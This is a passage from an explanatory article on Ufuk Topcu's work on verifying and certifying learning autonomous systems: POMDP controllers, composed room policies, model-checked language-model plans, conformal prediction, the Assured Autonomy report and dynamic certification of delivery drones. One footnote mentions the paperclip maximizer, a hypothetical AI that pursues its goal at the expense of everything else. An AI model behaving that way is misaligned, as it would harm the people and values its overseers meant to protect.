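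The guarantee applies to the extracted controller but not to the network, so engineers would have to deploy the controller. It also requires a complete POMDP, including its probabilities, whereas the group's shields for partial observability require only the possible transitions. The exact probability may also be disappointing, as on the 10-by-10 grid, where model checking showed that the agent fails 15% of the time. Jansen has since worked with Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues on models that are not fully known, in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

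### Combining separately trained parts

Many neural policies operate in environments too complex to model completely as a POMDP. Neary and Samyal's team therefore split the task into parts, measure how reliable each part is, and prove what those measurements imply for the whole task.

In their main example, a robot has to cross a labyrinth with a success probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, handles each room. Each policy has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The exit states for one room must also be entry states for the next, so that no policy starts from a position it wasn't trained for.

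Each room then becomes a single action c in a high-level model, which succeeds with probability p_c and otherwise fails for good. The p_c are unknown at first, so the model is a parametric MDP. The main theorem is that if every policy succeeds with probability at least p_c from *every* one of its entry states, the robot's real chance of completing the task is at least the chance computed in the high-level model. For example, a route through five rooms at 0.99 each succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The rooms do not have to be statistically independent, because each p_c holds wherever the previous policy leaves the robot.

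Neary and colleagues also use the theorem in reverse, with an optimiser that looks for the lowest room-by-room requirements that still give 0.95 overall. The algorithm trains the policy that is furthest below its requirement, measures it again and updates the plan. If a policy has used up its training budget, the optimiser can no longer set its requirement above what it has achieved, and may find a route around that room. Rooms that the plan does not use need no training. The trained policies can also be reused. In one experiment, the algorithm correctly predicted that a new combination of them would meet its specification in a new environment, without taking any steps there.

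The theorem is proved, but engineers have to check its premises with test runs. To be 95% confident that one policy succeeds at least 99% of the time, they need about 300 runs without a failure. If each of five such estimates has a 5% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high could reach 25%. The theorem also requires p_c to hold from the worst entry state, which tests from randomly chosen entry states might miss. It covers only the finished policies, so the robot may touch lava often during training.

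### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan for a task that it has never practised, such as "Look for cars. If there are none, cross. Otherwise, keep looking." *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), from Topcu's group, uses a model checker to improve such plans. The method turns each plan into an automaton whose states correspond to the plan's steps, then combines the automaton with a model of the environment. The model checker tests the combination against a list of specifications. Plans that satisfy more specifications rank higher, and the rankings serve as training data for the language model. Some earlier methods, which still involved people, used counterexamples to revise the prompt until a plan passed. The 2023 method is intended to work without human involvement.

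The model checker's verdict on a plan is a proof about that plan, provided the automaton and the model are right. Training makes the language model more likely to produce good plans, but it doesn't prove that every plan will be good. Engineers who want a guarantee for each plan have to keep running the checker after training and reject plans that fail.

A model that plans from camera images can also fail by misidentifying what is in front of it. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates *perception uncertainty*, about what the image shows, from *decision uncertainty*, about whether the plan is right. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A robot that cannot tell whether a shape is a cyclist or a signpost should look again from another angle, but another image will not help if it has recognised the cyclist and still plans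 to drive on.

The framework uses model checking to test plans against temporal logic specifications. It also uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces a model's single best guess with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers have 99 images with correct labels. They score each image as one minus the probability the model gave its correct label, and take the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new image, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off, perhaps "cyclist" and "signpost". If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability.

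This argument works for any model, however opaque, and needs no particular form of data distribution. *Proof-of-Perception* (2026) attaches such sets to every step of a vision model's reasoning and spends more computation on the uncertain ones. But the guarantee is weaker than a proof that a specification holds in every case the model allows:

- It permits errors. At 95% per crossing, a robot that makes 20 crossings should expect one mistake.
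- It is an average over all images. The method could be right 99% of the time by day and much less often at night, and still meet its target overall.
- It requires new images to resemble the old ones. Snow, a new city or a change in the robot's own route can break that assumption without any warning.

In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), which Topcu co-authored, several autonomous vehicles plan together by exchanging messages in ordinary language and use uncertainty to guide the planning. Communication could help with the parked van, since a car on the other side can report what is behind it. The robot's safety then depends partly on whether the other car recognises the scene correctly and describes it clearly.

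The weakest part of all these systems is the translation from words or images into a formal model. Suppose a plan is to "cross when the road is clear", and the translation turns "clear" into "no car in view". If the formal model contains no parked vans, every approaching car is in view, so the model checker will prove that the plan is safe in that model. On a real street, the robot can drive out in front of a car hidden by a van. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof contains no mistake.

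Specifications can go wrong in the same way. The "until" formula for the parcel box is a natural translation of "keep the box locked until you reach the door", but a robot that returns to the depot with a flat battery and a locked box violates it, even though the customer might find that acceptable. Engineers can catch some errors by testing whether the checker rejects plans they know are bad, but this only finds the errors they think to test for. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the translation itself, along with a check on the meaning of the formulas. Conformal prediction can limit how often translations are wrong across instructions similar to those used for calibration, but it cannot prove that a particular formula means what the person intended.

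## What does Topcu say guarantees can do for systems that learn?

Topcu treats guarantees as provisional because a correct proof can rest on a wrong model or specification. He wants engineers to keep revising the guarantees for as long as the system is in use. The sources for this view are his interviews and talks, and documents he wrote with many co-authors.

In an interview for the Oden Institute's *Robot Control* (2017), Topcu explained why autonomous systems need to learn: "We can't pre-program everything about an autonomous vehicle". He added that such a vehicle will sometimes have to respond on the fly. When people called Google's self-driving cars a great accomplishment, he replied that the Wright brothers' first flight was only the beginning of understanding aerospace engineering. In 2018 the US Air Force funded a project he led on systems that learn during operation. One aim, according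 to AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*, was to measure how the strength of a guarantee depends on the available data, prior knowledge and computing power.

In the abstract for a 2022 keynote, *Autonomous systems in the intersection of formal methods, learning, and controls*, Topcu argued that no single discipline can solve these problems. He reported that building physical and other prior knowledge into learning algorithms had made them several orders of magnitude more data-efficient. He again argued for combining disciplines in a seminar listed in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2025).

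### The Assured Autonomy report

In 2019 and 2020, Topcu chaired three workshops on *assurance*. Assurance is justified confidence, based on proof, testing or monitoring, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated context. More than 100 people from universities, industry, government and non-profits took part. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the resulting report, is a committee text, so it shows what Topcu was willing to endorse but not necessarily his own wording.

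The workshops started from the failure of existing tests. Aircraft software, for example, must meet "code coverage" requirements, which measure how much of a program the tests have run. In *Summary of the Safety, Verification, Certification Panel*, Topcu (2020) recorded the panel's observation that a single test case can satisfy such a requirement for a neural network. The network typically runs the same code on every image, so one picture of a cyclist can exercise all of it, but that test gives almost no evidence of whether the network will recognise the next cyclist.

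The committee concluded that assurance depends on context and is never final. Evidence that a delivery robot is safe in a dry suburb may not apply to an icy city centre. Engineers should therefore state what their evidence does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in the surroundings.

For components that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, the committee recommended designs that limit their influence and "rigorously vet the outputs". A shield does this for a learner's actions, but it cannot do it for perception because it relies on the observations it receives. Topcu and his co-authors thought engineers might be able to prove a control module correct, but that verification of neural perception "would necessarily be statistical". One reason is that nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cyclist, so there is no complete specification to verify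 the network against. Engineers can only measure how often the network is right on examples.

This limits the guarantee for the whole system. Suppose a controller provably avoids every car that the perception module detects, but the module may miss a car at one crossing in a thousand. The combined guarantee then covers only 999 crossings in a thousand. The committee called for better methods of combining guarantees from different tools.

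Learning adds another difficulty, because a proof made during design relies on knowledge that changes during operation. The committee wanted engineers to "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design". For the water tank, the engineers would keep measuring the inflow after installing the shield. If the inflow exceeded 2 litres a second, they would correct the abstraction and compute a new shield.

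Re-validation needs data from real use, which creates what the committee called a chicken-or-egg dilemma. Nobody should deploy autonomous systems at scale without assurance, but complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. The committee hoped regulators could resolve this by taking calculated risks. In his slides on *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu warned that too little assurance endangers the public now, while too much may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks.

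### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), with Topcu as last author, proposes a way to take such risks gradually. In conventional certification, a regulator typically tests a finished system against fixed requirements and then approves or rejects it. In *dynamic certification*, the regulator permits particular uses in particular contexts, such as delivering small parcels in a suburb in daylight, and revises these permissions as evidence accumulates.

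The model for this is drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, and widens the approval as further studies show that it is safe and effective. Bakirtzis and his co-authors call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, although they accept that regulators could not apply the same procedures to software. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas an update to a robot's software can make some of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

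Designers begin with a model that describes the system's modules, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each context, and the variations it should withstand. They can revise any of these during three stages of testing:

1. *Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or simulation. Designers check that the modules work together as intended and build a formal model of the system, often before the hardware exists and while changes are still cheap.
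2. *Transitional testing* takes place in the real world under close control, for example in an industrial park with little traffic. Testers deliberately put the system in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
3. *Confirmatory testing* takes place in ordinary use, but only in the permitted contexts and with close monitoring at first. The monitoring decreases as engineers learn how the system behaves.

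A surprise at any stage can send the design back to an earlier one.

The last stage also checks for systems that work as designed but serve the wrong values. For instance, a delivery robot might wait at a dropped kerb for a gap in the traffic, as its specification requires, and block a wheelchair user who needs to get past. Model checking would not find this fault if nobody had thought to include wheelchair users. Bakirtzis and colleagues expect many such conflicts to appear only when untrained people start using the system. In a footnote, they give the same diagnosis of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else, writing that it "simply has a different idea of 'success' than us."

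Apart from that footnote, these papers and interviews are about machines such as vehicles, drones and robots. In these sources, Topcu does not give a view on artificial general intelligence or the risk of human extinction.

The 2022 paper makes modest claims for its method: "It is impossible to make autonomous systems 100% safe 100% of the time". Guarantees may rest on wrong assumptions, so the authors aim for ones that people can believe and defend, and they rely on further testing to expose incorrect models.

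### A drone that loses its connection

Their main example is a drone that delivers parcels in an area where a wheeled robot is also making deliveries. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. At each step it may lose the connection, with probability p₁, and land where it is. It then stays on the ground until it reconnects, with probability p₂ per step. The specification is:

¬Crash U Goal

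The drone must reach its goal without a crash on the way, where a crash means that the landed drone and the robot are in the same place. The model is a grid of road intersections on which the robot moves at random.

Nobody knows p₁ or p₂ at the design stage, so the model is a *parametric MDP*, which leaves some probabilities as parameters. Parameters can also stand for design choices, such as the error rate of a camera system that engineers have not yet chosen. For each set of values, a model checker called Storm computes the best policy and its probability of success. Designers can then see which values would be good enough before they build anything.

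The authors first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal because both depend on signal strength. If so, the drone completes its mission at least about 93% of the time. If transitional or confirmatory testing shows that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the first stage and repeat the calculation with separate parameters.

A simpler case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the drone has only one risky cell to cross. If it has to land there, the robot arrives with probability 0.1 at each step. If the robot does not arrive, the drone reconnects with probability p₂ and gets away safely. The probability of a safe crossing is then:

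1 − p₁ × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p₂)

When p₁ and p₂ are equal, this never falls below 90%, because a drone that often loses its connection also regains it quickly. But with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.05, it is only 66%.

Assuming the two probabilities are equal is therefore not cautious. It is also physically odd, since a weak signal should make the drone lose its connection more often and regain it more slowly. The procedure would correct the mistake only after testers had measured both probabilities.

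With better data, the designers can turn the result into a condition for deployment, such as p₁ ≤ 0.15. In the one-cell case, this limit guarantees a safe crossing at least 85% of the time, even if the drone hardly ever reconnects. A suburb might meet the condition while a city does not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The regulator could then allow only suburban deliveries until the designers fit a better radio or the city gets more signal towers.

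If the city has safe landing places on its roofs, the drone can wait on one and cross to the next only when there is no risk of landing on the robot. This policy succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but the drone may wait a very long time. The formula sets no deadline, so a delivery that arrives hours late still counts as a success. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding the battery's charge to the model, which could change the list of permitted contexts again.

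The 93% success rate comes from a toy grid meant to illustrate the procedure, and it would be far too low for a service that makes thousands of flights a day. It is also the rate for the best policy at each value of the parameters, so a drone that flies a policy computed for the wrong value could do worse.

### Would it scale, and would it find the right faults?

The 2022 paper responds to the common objection that the models used in formal methods become too large to check. It says scalability "is not an issue within dynamic certification", because the formal model supplies only part of the evidence and testing supplies the rest. It adds in a footnote that partial models can still run into bottlenecks.

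This moves much of the difficulty into testing. Testers need about 300 faultless runs to show a 99% success rate, but about three million if the limit is one failure in a million, and they might have to start again after a software update. The formal model helps because testers can use it to decide what to measure. For example, it takes far fewer flights to estimate how often a radio link drops than to estimate how often crashes happen. This only works if the model includes the main causes of crashes.

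Leveson and Thomas (2023) raise a more basic problem in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*. They do not discuss dynamic certification, but they argue that most software-related accidents happen when the software does exactly what its requirements specify and the requirements are wrong. Formal methods can show that software meets its requirements without showing that the requirements are safe. Writing requirements in a formal language may even make mistakes harder to catch, because the experts who could spot them may be unable to read the language. Leveson and Thomas cite the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said in 1996 that formal-methods researchers, himself included, had misjudged which problems mattered most in practice.

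Topcu and his co-authors agree with much of this. They also want engineers to consider safety from the start of a design. They use formal models early to question requirements, and late to prove that a system meets them. Early modeling can expose conflicts between requirements, as with the Singapore driving rules, but it is less useful for finding a requirement that everyone has forgotten, so the later stages of testing are very important.

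The disagreement is sharper about probability, because Leveson and Thomas reject assigning failure probabilities to software, whereas a parametric MDP may include the error rate of a perception module. Such a rate is meaningful for a fixed network under stable conditions. It becomes unreliable when either the network or the conditions change, and dynamic certification is supposed to handle those changes.

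*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), a follow-up by Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, including Topcu, presented dynamic certification as a way to regulate AI in physical machines. Regulators might first allow a drone to fly over rural areas in daylight, and later over towns or at night. They could also restrict or withdraw permission if the drone's performance got worse or new risks appeared.

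The follow-up is more cautious about whether regulators could do this today. They would need simulations that include realistic pedestrians, standards precise enough to test, and ways to tell whether a system serves the intended values. Without these, the paper warns, dynamic certification could become "a mere regulatory checklist" that repeats the current practice of deploying systems and monitoring them. It argues that this practice is likely to lead to repeated failures, because monitoring alone often reveals a danger only after it has caused harm.

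### The 2026 projects

Topcu now leads a US defence research project on dynamic certification that involves six universities. Levy (2026), in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, describes three research directions. The first is to record what designers, operators and users expect of a safe system, and how those expectations change. The second is to develop verification methods that let a system keep learning while maintaining measurable safety margins. The third is to find out how guarantees weaken outside the conditions engineers tested, and how a system could respond to situations nobody foresaw. The planned test domains are firefighting on ships and countermeasures against underwater mines.

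In that February announcement, Topcu said that autonomous systems and the contexts in which people use them evolve, and that certification "needs to account for that evolution rather than ignore it." In March, he told The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper, that current certification works like a final exam with a "fixed checklist" of challenges. He wanted continuous evaluation instead, as systems, their environments and "our expectations of what 'safe' means change".

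David Fridovich-Keil, who also leads a research group at the Center for Autonomy, was less sure this is achievable. "I think even what is possible is still an open question," he told the newspaper. His ideal outcome would be to discover the limits of dynamic safety systems. The project's third direction could help find those limits, even if they turn out to be discouraging.

Fridovich-Keil also said that the safety problem for autonomous vehicles is "for all intents and purposes … solved", while Topcu said that the core challenges have stayed the same. The newspaper cited Robotaxi Tracker, a site that uses US government data and lists 51 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in Austin since June 2025, six of them with minor injuries. Without the distance driven and a comparison with human drivers, these numbers cannot show whether the problem is solved. Even a good safety record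 in one city does not show how far a permit should extend after a software update or a move to a city with snow.

In April, Topcu told the Oden Institute that the central question in dynamic certification is how much people now know about a system's behavior, under what conditions that knowledge applies, and how sure of it they can be. Engineers can answer part of this question with a proof, as long as they keep checking its assumptions.

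His claim that the meaning of "safe" changes is more open to dispute. Expectations can become laxer as well as stricter, for example if people get used to minor collisions. Regulators would then have to decide whose expectations count. Levy's summary lists designers, operators and users as examples, but a pedestrian in the robot's path may be none of these.

### Human supervision

Topcu does not assume that a human supervisor will handle whatever a proof leaves out. In the 2017 interview, he said that people are better than robots at filling in missing information, but that someone who manages ten robots "will get tired easily." He was then studying how to design controls that account for the weaknesses of both people and robots. A future system might measure how alert a person is and decide from moment to moment how much control to give them.

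The 2020 committee added that operators need to understand why a system acts as it does so that they can judge when to override it. If a system is unreliable or hard to understand, people may refuse to use it, or they may trust it too much. A formal guarantee could lead operators to trust a system too much if they hear that it is "proved safe" but not under what conditions.

In 2026 Topcu described autonomy as "elevating the level of abstraction at which humans and machines interact." With the delivery robot, a person would name the customer, and the robot would work out the route and when to cross each road. The supervisor would have less to do but may also notice fewer problems. HAMLET, a further five-year defence project listed on the Center for Autonomy's *News* page, will develop ways to test and verify autonomous systems that make ethical decisions.
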